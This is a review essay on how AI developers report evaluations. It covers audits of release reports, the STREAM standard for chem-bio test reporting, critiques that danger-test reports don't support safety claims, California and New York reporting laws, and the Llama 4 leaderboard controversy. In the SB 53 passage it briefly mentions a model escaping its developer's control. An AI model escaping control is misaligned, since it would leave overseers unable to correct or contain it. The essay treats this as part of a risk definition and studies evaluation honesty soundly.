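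Comparing scores can't reveal a topic that a developer ignored. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) looked for such gaps in 186 reports that developers published when they released their models. They also examined 248 later sources, 211 of them produced entirely by outsiders. The study covered seven topics: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance for different groups of people, environmental impact, privacy, financial cost, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content.

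Each source received a score from 0 to 3 for its detail on a topic. A report scored 0 if it didn't mention the topic, 1 for a vague remark that the developer checks for the problem, 2 for a concrete result with little explanation, and 3 for enough detail to understand the result in context. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outsiders' reports 2.64. The 186 release reports alone seem to have averaged 0.56, based on the paper's quarterly averages, so the 0.77 presumably includes reports that developers published later.

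This comparison is harsher on developers than it should be. The researchers found outside studies by searching for papers on each topic, so a paper about bias was very likely to discuss bias in detail. A search for papers on electricity use wouldn't find outsiders who ignored it, but a developer who ignored it received a zero. The gap remained large on all seven topics in a regression that accounted for differences between developers, countries and years, but the regression can't correct for the difference in how the researchers selected sources.

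Comparing developers' reports with their own earlier ones avoids the problem and shows that reporting has declined. The average score for environmental impact in release reports fell from 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.5 a year later and 0.18 in the third quarter of 2025. The average for bias fell less steadily, from 1.5 in early 2023 to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025, then recovered to 1.09 in the next quarter, which had only 11 models. Because different companies release models in different quarters, Reuel and colleagues also followed individual companies over time. Meta described its bias tests in detail for OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, but mentioned them only vaguely for its latest model in the study. Google's and Anthropic's reporting declined in a similar way.

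The fall in environmental reporting is hard to explain by a lack of know-how, since Meta averaged 2.75 on the topic across its releases, while Anthropic and Mistral averaged 0.0. That explanation is more plausible for privacy and moderation work, which has few reliable measures, though staff the researchers interviewed also gave commercial and political reasons for some of the omissions.

Outsiders can fill in some of what developers omit. They can test a model for bias without the company's help, but they depend on the company to disclose how much electricity it uses and what it pays its content moderators. Only 8% of developers' reports covered moderation work, and outsiders had published almost nothing about it either.

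In this audit, the researchers scored only whether a report described its tests, so a detailed account of a badly designed test could still earn a high mark of 3.

### A standard for reports on chemical and biological tests

Tests for chemical and biological weapons were outside that study's scope. For these, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, drew up a reporting standard after consulting 23 experts from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies. STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups:

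- the threat that the test is meant to inform, and what a high or low score would show
- how the test's makers wrote the questions and how the answers are marked
- which version of the model the developer tested, with which safeguards, and how it elicited the model's full ability
- the scores, their uncertainty and the number of runs
- how human experts did on the same test, or another point of comparison
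- how the developer reached its overall conclusion, and whether anyone disagreed

A report earns a full point, half a point or nothing on each criterion. For example, it earns half a point for stating whether a score could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks a dangerous ability. To earn the full point, it must give the score ranges and state whether the developer chose them before or after the test.

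Such evidence can sometimes "rule out" an ability but not "rule it in". McCaslin and colleagues imagine a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting on which science undergraduates score 60%. Because the test is much easier than helping with real laboratory work, a model that scored below 60% would almost certainly lack expert skill, but a higher score would be only weak evidence of danger. The developer would then need to test further.

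The standard also addresses the excuse that details might help an attacker. A developer can leave out sensitive information without losing marks if it shows the information to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and publishes that body's statement about it. This lets someone outside the developer check that the withheld information exists.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies the standard to reports from spring 2025 on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The three researchers had helped design the standard. For most of the tests, two of the researchers graded the report separately, and then all three met to settle disagreements. They then sent their findings to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections.

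This comparison used 23 criteria. Eight were fully met by at least one report, and 16 were at least partly met by at least one. No single account of a test came close to meeting 16. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria on one biology test but only 8 of 22 on another. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google's was 5 of 19. Each company could therefore have improved its report considerably just by copying what its rivals already did.

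No report met the remaining seven criteria. None gave an example question from a test, a full account of elicitation, or the results that would have changed the company's conclusion. The last omission is the most serious, because readers can't tell whether the company would have treated any score as bad news.

Some omissions hid how capable a model was. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models on six tests but not with people. Reed and colleagues added human scores from other publications and found that the model beat experts on three tests and roughly matched them on the other three. The virology comparison is unfair to the experts, who took a harder version of the test.

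The format of that same test, the Virology Capabilities Test, affected OpenAI's report too. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one correct answer, and o3 scored 59%, the same as the older o1. The test's makers recommend a harder version, in which the model has to pick out every correct answer. When they ran it, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the easier version had hidden progress in a dangerous ability. But the makers published their recommendation only after OpenAI's report came out, and OpenAI clearly explained a format change that made another biology test harder, so there is little reason to think it meant to mislead readers.

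Reed and colleagues chose reports that were among the most detailed of their time, so their findings provide little evidence about developers that published less or nothing. All three reports came out before STREAM existed, and reporting has probably improved since. For example, Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 includes a human comparison for its virology score but omits the model version, which STREAM would also require.

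### Whether the danger tests support the developers' conclusions

A report can describe its tests well and still draw a conclusion that they don't support. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks what AI companies do about safety on his website AI Lab Watch, argues in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025) that this is usual at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. He reasons that a test can show a model is safe only if someone explains which scores would have shown it to be dangerous. The companies mostly don't explain this, and many of the scores look high. Their models might still be safe, but the reports give readers little reason to think so.

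His strongest examples are about biology. OpenAI stated that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats but could not yet do so. On three of its four biology tests, o3 matched or beat human experts, and on the fourth it did so well that OpenAI considered the test nearly saturated. OpenAI didn't explain how it concluded from these results that o3 still couldn't help novices in this way. Anthropic decided that Claude Sonnet 4 was below its threshold for biological weapons, and repeatedly pointed out that it was less capable than Claude Opus 4. That comparison doesn't show that Sonnet 4 was below the threshold, because Anthropic thought Opus 4 might be dangerous, and a weaker model could be too.

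The hacking results are more mixed. OpenAI ruled out dangerous ability partly because its models didn't do well enough on professional-level "capture the flag" challenges, which are hacking puzzles. Yet its Deep Research system had solved 70% of them, and OpenAI didn't state what percentage would be enough. Stein-Perlman is less critical of DeepMind, whose hacking scores he thinks were low enough to suggest safety, although DeepMind gave no threshold either.

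He also argues that poor elicitation makes the published danger scores too low:

| Developer | Test | Developer's first result | Result with different elicitation or scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, with Claude Sonnet 3.6 | 0.21 | 0.51, from the independent evaluator METR |
| Google DeepMind | Its only test of AI research ability | about 0.15 | about 0.72, after DeepMind rescored it to allow several attempts |
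| Meta | One set of hacking tests | 5% | 100%, from outside researchers |

Stein-Perlman admits that he deliberately picked bad examples because too little is public for a systematic survey. Anthropic had also warned that its RE-Bench scores were not directly comparable with METR's. Still, the pattern fits developers' incentive to try harder on tests of useful abilities than on tests of dangerous ones. On GPQA, a test of science questions, developers' scores are about the same as an outsider's or slightly higher, while in these examples their scores on tests of dangerous abilities are far lower. This contrast is only suggestive, because answering a science question takes much less elicitation than a long research task. The gap might have appeared even if the developers had tried equally hard on both.

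No identified company representative replied in the discussion under his post. One commenter defended the companies' high thresholds, arguing that current tests don't require a model to keep track of a long project or learn as it goes, while doing real damage probably would. A model could therefore beat experts on the tests and still be of little use to someone building a weapon. This is a reasonable argument for a high threshold, and it makes weak elicitation matter less. But companies should make such arguments in their own reports, and the commenter agreed that Anthropic hadn't explained its reasoning.

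Reed and colleagues suggest another defence, which is that the science of these tests is young, so a company may have good reason to weigh all the evidence together instead of committing to a number. They reply that the company could still publish, in advance, a list of results that would make it more worried, and revise it as it learned more. That seems right, and it would require very little of the company.

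Stein-Perlman's central point therefore holds for the reports he discusses. The STREAM comparison supports it, since it found that none of the three reports stated what would have changed the company's conclusion. But both critiques rely heavily on the same few 2025 reports, so they shouldn't count as two separate surveys of the industry.

The argument about biology has become less pressing for Anthropic, which now treats its leading models as past the threshold. Automated AI research is now the harder case. Anthropic set limits for it in advance, as its critics wanted, but relied mainly on its staff's judgment once Claude Opus 4.6 had roughly reached them. A published threshold helps readers notice such a decision but doesn't prevent the company from making it.

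### What the law requires developers to report

At least three American states (California, New York and Illinois) have passed laws about these reports. California's SB 53 came first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

California's SB 53 places its main reporting duties on companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a transparency report by the time they release a new model (text of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The report must summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card that includes all this meets the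 requirement.

The law defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, to cover a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also have contributed in one of a few ways, such as by giving expert help with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without human supervision, or escaping its developer's control. The law doesn't cover bias, electricity use or inflated coding scores, or any model trained with less computing power than the limit, however capable it is. The definitions may change, but a state department only has to recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update them.

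The law requires only summaries of the assessments. A developer doesn't have to list its runs, publish its settings or mention the tests it abandoned, so a report could comply while failing most of STREAM's criteria. Developers may also redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, as long as they describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

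SB 53 also forbids any "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it. The ban doesn't apply to statements that the company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. In the hacking test from section 1, a developer reported 46% although all ten runs averaged 50.8%, just above its threshold. If the author knew this and wrote that 46% was the average of every run, the statement would break the law. A true statement about six selected runs could still count as misleading, and an author who left out the other four because they were high would struggle to show good faith. If staff had sincerely convinced themselves that they should drop the four high runs, the case would depend on whether a court thought it reasonable to check only those runs for faults. An honest error in a script would probably be exempt.

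According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, legislators added this exemption late, while narrowing the bill, and also reduced the maximum fine from $10 million. The final maximum is $1 million per violation, at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to face it. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty. The law separately protects employees who report certain dangers or violations, and their reports may be the most likely way for a misleading statement to come to light.

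A ban on misleading statements might also lead companies to say less. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* objects that the ban gives companies a reason to avoid the subject of catastrophic risk. Large developers can't avoid it completely, because they must publish their summaries, but they can keep these short and say little in interviews. The commenter offers no evidence that this has happened.

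Developers also use powerful models inside the company, sometimes before releasing them. SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from this use, normally every three months. The public can't obtain these summaries through a records request. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that neither SB 53 nor the European Union's code of practice specifies what information about such models a developer has to disclose.

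New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is very similar to California's law. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed the final, amended version on March 27, 2026. The amended text from the New York State Senate repeats California's rules on transparency reports and false statements almost word for word, including the exemption for good faith. The act allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

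To enforce its law, New York is also setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services that can write further rules and with which large developers must register. The state's Attorney General announced an AI enforcement unit on November 17, 2026, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes a new state centre at Binghamton University that will independently evaluate advanced AI systems. It also notes that Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027, has similar requirements to New York's law and adds independent audits of developers' safety compliance. Independent tests and audits could do more for honest reporting than the ban on false statements, because an enforcer with only the published report is unlikely to discover that it is misleading.

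Congress could still override some of these rules. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July 2026, would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers about risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. On November 19, one of the bill's sponsors outlined a revision that would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by December 2, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

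### What an audit of documents can't find

An auditor who has only a developer's documents can establish that something is missing, but usually can't tell why. If one developer never tested its model for bias, and another tested it, disliked the result and left it out, both release reports would score 0 for bias in the audit by Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues. A third developer might leave out a biology result because a government adviser asked it to.

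Omitting an entire test can make a report look better. Reed and colleagues graded only the tests that appeared in each report, so a developer that dropped its worst-documented test would raise its average. STREAM gives a mark for stating the number of runs behind a score, but a developer that made fifty runs and reported only five could write "five" and earn the mark. Reuel and colleagues excluded pilot runs and decisions made before testing from *Evaluation Cards* because published results seldom contain any trace of them.

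Rerunning a test doesn't show how many times the developer ran it. If Epoch gets 84% where a developer reported 86%, the developer might have run the test once and been slightly lucky, or run it twenty times and picked a good result. SB 53's five-year rule doesn't help either, because it covers information that a developer removed from a published document, and unpublished runs were never in one. Counting those runs requires a record that the developer doesn't control, such as a public leaderboard's log of every model tested.

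## Private testing on a public leaderboard and the case of Llama 4

Chatbot Arena is a website where anyone can compare AI models. A visitor types in a question, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. The site launched in May 2023 as a project at the University of California, Berkeley, and later changed its name to LMArena and then to Arena. Willison (2025) writes in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that people now judge billions of dollars of investment by the site's scores.

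Developers can also test unreleased models on the site under code names. They get the results privately, but the site keeps the votes, and ordinary visitors see the code-named models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) was therefore able to count tests that developers had never published, which outsiders can rarely do.

### How votes become a score

The site ranks AI models with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 also used to rate players in games and sports. Ranking by share of wins would be unfair because some models face stronger opponents than others. The method gives each AI model a strength. If model A has strength a and model B has strength b, A should win a/(a + b) of their contests. The site's software finds the strengths that best fit all the votes and converts them to a scale on which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one.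 A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time, and a lead of 17 points about 52%. The method can rank two models that have never been compared directly, as long as a chain of shared opponents connects them.

The scores are uncertain because each model gets a limited number of votes. For evenly matched models, the standard error is about 347 points divided by the square root of the number of votes. That is 11 points after 1,000 votes, the minimum the site now requires to list a model, and 6.3 points after 3,000.

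The method also assumes that the votes are a fair sample of how people would vote. Best-of-N selection breaks this assumption even when every vote is genuine. The developer picks the winning variant partly because its votes were lucky, and the software cannot correct for the variants that are missing.

### Counting the private variants

Singh and colleagues combined several sets of records, mostly from January 2024 to April 2025, that covered 2 million battles (contests between two models), 243 models and 42 providers. The site's public data leave out private tests, so the researchers also wrote a program that collected about 150 battles a day between January and March 2025. The program asked each model what it was and who had trained it. This didn't affect the rankings, because the site throws out votes from conversations in which a model reveals its identity.

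The program attributed 64 private models to ten organisations and found 14 more that it couldn't attribute to anyone. Meta, which released Llama 4 in April, had 27 private models on the main leaderboard, while Google had 10 and Amazon had 7. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that interpret images. The researchers found no private models from academic laboratories.

The figure of 27 is an estimate. One variant, code-named "kronus", identified itself as Meta's 73 times, but none of the seven called "unicorn-engine" did so more than four times. A model that another company had built on Llama might also identify itself as Meta's, and models sometimes get their origins wrong, as when some of the site's own experimental models claimed to be ChatGPT. Two code names can also refer to the same model. The program collected only a small sample of battles, so it may also have missed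 some variants. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes several of the study's claims, but not this count.

Eight of the study's 13 authors worked at Cohere, an AI developer that competes on the leaderboard. The others were at universities and the Allen Institute for AI. The paper discloses this and explains that the study began when Cohere's staff noticed that the site was showing one of their models to voters less often than rival models. Cohere stands to gain if people trust its rivals' scores less. This conflict of interest is a bigger concern for the paper's simulations, which rely on assumptions the authors chose, than for the count, because they published the code names and examples of the models' answers.

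Private tests also give developers data, because each battle shows them a real user's question. The study estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (ones that anyone can download) had together received 29.7%. To test how much such data help, the researchers trained three versions of a small Cohere model, with 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples taken from the site. They compared each with a Llama model on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena users. As the share of Arena data increased, the win rate rose from 23.5% to 42.7% to 49.9%, but scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell slightly. LMArena objects, fairly, that an AI judged the ArenaHard answers, so the experiment doesn't show how much a model would gain with human voters. But ArenaHard rankings have closely matched the site's in the past,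 and a developer that can see what voters ask has an advantage in pleasing them.

The study also found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although the site listed only 47 as retired. When users' questions change, a model that has stopped appearing keeps a score based on the old ones.

### How many points private testing is worth

The study's most quoted number, a gain of about 100 points from picking the best of ten variants, comes from a simulation. Singh and colleagues assumed that the true scores of a developer's variants follow a bell curve centred on 1200. They drew up to 50 variants at random, kept the best, and averaged the result over 100 repetitions. An appendix on the same simulation gives a gain of only 50 points for 20 variants. The two results imply bell curves with very different standard deviations, about 65 points for the first and 27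 for the second.

LMArena replied that the paper's choice of spread was arbitrary and that the spread determines the answer. This is correct, but the simulation as described in the paper also draws the variants' true scores, so it involves no voting luck. The winner is therefore 100 points better at pleasing voters, and a developer that released it would be publishing an accurate score.

Luck alone is worth much less, as both sides' calculations show:

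| Source of the estimate | Variants tested | What differs between the variants | Gain for the best one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues, main text | 10 | True quality | about 100 points |
| Singh and colleagues, appendix | 20 | True quality | 50 points |
| Singh and colleagues, formula | 50, with 3,000 votes each | Luck only | 17.7 points |
| LMArena | 50, with 3,000 votes each | Apparently luck only | about 11 points |

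The formula behind the 17.7 is an approximation that gives too high a result for 50 variants. An exact calculation gives about 14 points, which is closer to LMArena's figure. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical critique of the simulation, likewise estimates the effect at about a tenth of what the study claimed. For 27 equally good variants, luck would add about 13 points if each had 3,000 votes, or 22 points if each had 1,000.

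Variants differ in quality as well as luck. Singh and colleagues use an example in which the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. In that case, with 3,000 votes each, the highest-scoring of 27 variants would score about 42 points above the average variant, and about 38 of those points would reflect its higher quality.

The researchers also ran an experiment on the live site. In March 2025 they submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling the operators they were the same. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. The researchers also submitted two slightly different versions of Aya-Vision-32B, each a little better than the other on some benchmarks. These scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

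LMArena complains that the paper left out the confidence intervals, which were about 27 points either way for the higher-scoring of the identical copies and 20 for the lower. The intervals overlap, so the scores are no evidence that the copies differ, but the copies were already known to be identical. The paper's point was that a developer can publish whichever copy scored higher by luck, even when the intervals overlap. With this much uncertainty, identical copies would score at least 17 points apart about a third of the time. The 38-point gap is harder to interpret because it may reflect a difference in quality as well as luck. If those scores were as uncertain as the first pair, luck alone would produce such a gap about 3% of the time.

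The two sides also disagree about whether the site favoured large companies. Singh and colleagues describe an unstated policy that let a few providers test many variants. LMArena answers that its policy on unreleased models has been public since March 2024, that any developer may use it, and that Cohere had tested nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI. But Cohere's staff say they learned that some providers were testing several variants only when they questioned the operators in late 2024. LMArena also promised that a future policy would state explicitly that every developer may test several variants. So although private testing was public knowledge, the public probably didn't know that developers were free to test many variants at once.

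LMArena defends private testing. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, it said it is "a positive thing" if testing helps developers build models that people prefer. That defence is reasonable as long as the developer releases the model that scored best.

### The Llama 4 that voters liked and the one Meta released

Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, on April 5, 2025. In its announcement, Meta advertised that "an experimental chat version" of Maverick had scored 1417 on LMArena, second to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. But people who downloaded Maverick got a different version. The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) reported that Meta's own materials described the tested version as "optimized for conversationality".

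LMArena said within days that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to voters. A Meta spokesperson told The Verge that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants". heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules did not specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name on the site. So Meta's statement about the score was literally true, and a careful reader could have noticed the label. But the score was of little use to anyone choosing a model, because they couldn't get the version LMArena had tested.

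LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles. That version's answers were long and heavily formatted, with many emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). When LMArena adjusted the scores for length and formatting, the model fell from second place to fifth. LMArena also tested the released version, which ranked 32nd on April 12. The Decoder warns against reading too much into ranks, since many models' scores were close together.

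Best-of-N luck probably explains little of the fall from second to 32nd. In Cohere's experiment, a 17-point gap made a difference of five places and a 38-point gap made a difference of ten. If scores were about as close together higher up the table, 13 points of luck would have lifted Maverick by about four places. Most of the difference must have come from Meta's customisation. More votes wouldn't have corrected it, because people really did prefer the experimental version's answers.

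A more serious accusation spread at about the same time. Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations* traces it to a post on a Chinese website by someone who claimed to have resigned from Meta. The post alleged that company leaders had suggested mixing benchmark questions into the model's later training. Ahmad Al-Dahle, then Meta's head of generative AI, called this "simply not true" and said "we would never do that." He attributed the uneven quality users had noticed to outside services still adjusting their software to run the models.

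Some evidence supports his explanation of the uneven results. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, raised Scout's overall score from 36 to 43 after it began to accept multiple-choice answers in the form "The best answer is A". This shows that a scoring rule can make a model look worse than it is, but it isn't evidence about how Meta trained Llama 4. Epoch AI later gave Maverick a score on GPQA Diamond close to Meta's own, but that isn't evidence about the training either, because a model that had memorised the questions would do well whoever tested it. A held-out test, whose questions are kept from the people who train the model, would have been more informative. Without one, the only evidence is the anonymous post that made the accusation and Meta's own denial.

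### What Yann LeCun added

In January 2026 the Financial Times published an interview with Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist. Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* quotes him as saying that Llama 4's results "were fudged a little bit". By his account, the team used different models for different benchmarks to get higher scores.

LeCun's words match what Meta disclosed about the leaderboard in April 2025. They also suggest that Meta used special versions on other benchmarks, but the evidence for that is much weaker. Kahn (2026), in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, writes that Meta later admitted to using unreleased versions tuned for particular tasks. He doesn't quote the admission, and Meta's statements from the week of the release mention only the chat version. Epoch's score on GPQA Diamond was similar to Meta's, which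 is evidence against the use of a special version on at least that benchmark.

LeCun was senior enough to know what had happened. He was also leaving to found his own AI company and has repeatedly called large language models a dead end on the way to superintelligence, so he isn't a neutral witness. In the remarks Slashdot quotes, he doesn't name the other benchmarks or say how he knew.

LeCun also said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was "really upset and basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved", and then "sidelined the entire GenAI organisation", the division responsible for the model. He said that many people had left and that more would leave.

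The reorganisation is well documented. Kahn reports that in June 2025 Meta spent $14.3 billion on a 49% stake in the data company Scale AI. It made Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, its first chief AI officer and put him in charge of a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Kahn, too, presents this as a response to Llama 4. But critics had also dismissed the model as a failure, so Meta would have had reason to reorganise even if all the model's scores had been sound. LeCun is the only source for the claim that Zuckerberg lost confidence in the people involved.

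His account also leaves unclear what Zuckerberg was upset about. If staff had shown him the flattering scores without explaining how they got them, they misled their chief executive as well as the public. If he knew about the experimental version and was angry about the reception, we can infer much less from the episode about how honestly Meta's staff reported to him. Staff had passed on at least some bad news before the launch. The Verge cites a report in The Information that Meta had repeatedly delayed Llama 4 because it fell short of internal expectations.

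The affair has hurt Meta's credibility. When the company published competitive scores for its next model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, Kahn reminded readers of Llama 4 and said independent experts would have to confirm the new scores.

### What the site changed, and what it still keeps private

In its reply to the study, LMArena promised to mark the winner's score as provisional if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, until the winner had 2,000 new votes after release. By September 2025, LMArena was applying a broader rule, which marks the score of any privately tested model as preliminary until the model has "enough" new votes. The rule doesn't define "enough" or specify whether LMArena then drops the old votes. If LMArena keeps them, an equal number of new votes would only halve the part of the score that is due to luck.

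LMArena also became more open about its public models. In its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, it introduced a public list of retired models in June 2025 and promised to share all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July.

Other changes would make it harder to repeat what Meta did with Maverick. *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena's policy of April 30, 2026, allows a developer to have a model listed up to two weeks before its general release, but the developer must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. Developers also can't stop a test of an already public model, and Arena will publish the score whatever it is.

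Singh and colleagues had asked the site to publish every private score permanently and to limit each developer to a small number of variants, for example three at a time. A later version of the policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still requires neither. A developer can test as many unreleased variants as the site has room for, withdraw any of them before the voting finishes, and receive the results in private.

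The researchers could estimate how many variants Meta tested because the site showed them to the public, which wouldn't have happened if Meta had run the tests on its own servers. They couldn't estimate how much Meta gained from choosing among the variants because only the site and the developers had the private scores.

LMArena could settle much of the dispute from its own records. By its second anniversary, it had run more than 300 pre-release tests, compared with about 400 public models. For every variant that a developer tested privately and then released unchanged, LMArena could compare the scores from votes cast before and after release. The average drop would show how much luck had inflated the earlier scores, without assuming a bell curve.

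## What people who run evaluations say about pressure, silence and ignored results

A leaderboard's logs can show how many variants a developer tested, but not why staff ran one test, skipped another or kept a result to themselves. Researchers have begun to ask the people who do the testing, but they have interviewed few so far, and most of those interviewed build products on existing models instead of training their own.

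### Topics that developers play down

Reuel and colleagues audited what release reports omit about social harms, and also interviewed ten people for 45 to 90 minutes each in September and October 2025. The paper describes the interviewees as representatives of for-profit and non-profit model developers, but according to its list of interviewees, five worked at for-profit companies, two at non-profits, two at universities and one at a civil society organisation.

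One person who works on model design at a for-profit company said that bias gets reasonable attention but isn't a priority, and that in the current political climate it's "something we downplay". The same person said that tests often run only if they support product adoption, affect business metrics, "or if regulation forces us". Another person, who develops tests, also at a for-profit company, called the environment "a touchy subject" and said that companies report nothing because they don't want to look bad.

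A company that plays down a topic may have results it would prefer people not to notice, or it may have no results to hide because it never ran the test. The model designer's list suggests that skipping tests is common, which fits the economic argument that developers will cut optional research into harms before they cut tests of useful abilities. The remark about the environment is weaker evidence because it was about companies in general and may have been a guess about other people's motives.

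Interviewees also gave innocent reasons. One said designing a new way to measure social harms takes an enormous amount of time, and another said non-profits lack the staff. A university researcher said companies concentrate on toxic content because it could embarrass them and fits the way they already manage risk, while bias and unequal performance threaten their reputation less. The audit gives this account some support, since reports covered sensitive content more consistently than any other topic.

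The interviewers showed people graphs of the reporting trends and asked them to explain what they saw. This gets people talking, but it also invites them to theorize about decisions they may know nothing about. The researchers found interviewees through their own contacts and referrals, and one author picked the quotations. The model designer mentioned "places like OpenAI and Anthropic", which suggests the designer works somewhere else.

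The interview guide included a question about whether the organisation had run tests that it didn't report, and why. This was the most useful question for judging honesty, but interviewers could skip that part of the guide, and the paper quotes no direct answer. Interviewees could also decline any question they weren't permitted to answer, so confidentiality rules may have kept some of the best evidence out of the study.

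### Bad scores that nobody acts on

Staff can also measure a problem, report it honestly to their colleagues, and find that nothing happens. For *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 people who build products on existing language models, such as software that writes up medical consultations or searches legal documents. Their employers ranged from firms with fewer than five people to Fortune 500 companies. Seventeen of the 19 had trouble turning test results into improvements.

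The trouble was usually technical. These products combine a model with a prompt, a system for finding documents and many adjustable settings, and a low score doesn't show which of them is at fault. One data scientist said that the cause can be a combination of six components, and that finding it takes a whole new set of tests. Another team learned from a young Black woman that their chatbot seemed patronising. They believed her and wanted to fix it, but they couldn't tell from her comment whether to change the prompt, the chatbot's persona or the length of its answers. So "17 of 19" is not the share of teams that ignore bad news.

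A few of the interviews do describe something like that. One woman, who works on AI governance at a company with more than 500 employees, had helped introduce a score for "groundedness", which measures whether a chatbot's answers are based on the documents it was given. She asked what the team would do about a score of 0.5, and whether they would withdraw the product if the scores were bad. Nobody would commit to more than monitoring trends, and she concluded that "potentially we just ignore it if we don't like it".

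She was describing what might happen and cited no case of the team ignoring a score. But a team with no rule has to decide what 0.5 means after seeing it, when everybody knows which interpretation would delay the product. The 2025 biology reports that Reed and colleagues graded had the same omission. Finding it in ordinary product teams too is a little surprising, because they can't justify it by saying that the details might help someone build a weapon.

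According to a data scientist at another large company, when results arrive late, colleagues say "We're pushing it live and we'll deal with it later", and the team is then stuck with known faults that nobody will pay to fix. A fault that would take two days to correct during design might postpone a launch by weeks if found late, so a manager needs much stronger evidence before acting on it. Launching with known faults can still be reasonable if they are minor and users know about them, but we can't tell from the quotation how serious these were.

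Some participants had found ways around the problem. The same data scientist starts by listing what must not happen, turns the list into requirements, and ties each test to a requirement, so a failed test shows which requirement the product doesn't meet. Van der Maden and colleagues recommend writing down each component's most likely failure, how the team would notice it, and what the team could change. The advice is sensible, but it comes from people's accounts of their own work, and nobody has compared teams that follow it with teams that don't.

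The study's participants came from professional networks, social media and industry conferences. Van der Maden and colleagues point out that recruiting this way may have brought in people who already care about testing and missed teams that have given up on it. If so, the typical product team may be worse at testing than these interviews suggest.

### What a larger survey at Microsoft found

In *Beyond the Comfort Zone*, Nahar, Kästner and colleagues (2024) studied Microsoft teams that were adding language models to the company's products. They interviewed 26 people and then emailed a survey to 12,878 staff who had contributed to software projects containing language-model code. They received 332 responses, including 182 to the questions about language models.

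| Problem | Share of respondents reporting it |
|---|---|
| Manual testing is common but slow and inefficient | 76.6% |
| Tests that use language models are unreliable, and it often takes several attempts to find out why one failed | 65.6% |
| Teams choose their metrics ad hoc | 46.5% |
| Teams lack proper ways to evaluate their products, or apply them inconsistently | 36.3% |
| Teams use common metrics without considering whether they suit the product | 31.2% |

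Van der Maden and colleagues cite this study to claim that only 36.3% of teams have proper evaluation mechanisms. In the original table, the figure appears to be the share of respondents who said such mechanisms were lacking, which is almost the opposite.

The 65.6% survey figure matters most for honesty, because an unreliable test gives staff a sound reason to rerun it when the score is bad. The figure doesn't show whether they rerun it as often when the score is good. One engineer said of his team's metrics, "We just pick the ones that we are interested in." That would make it easy to pick metrics after seeing the results, though he didn't say the team did this.

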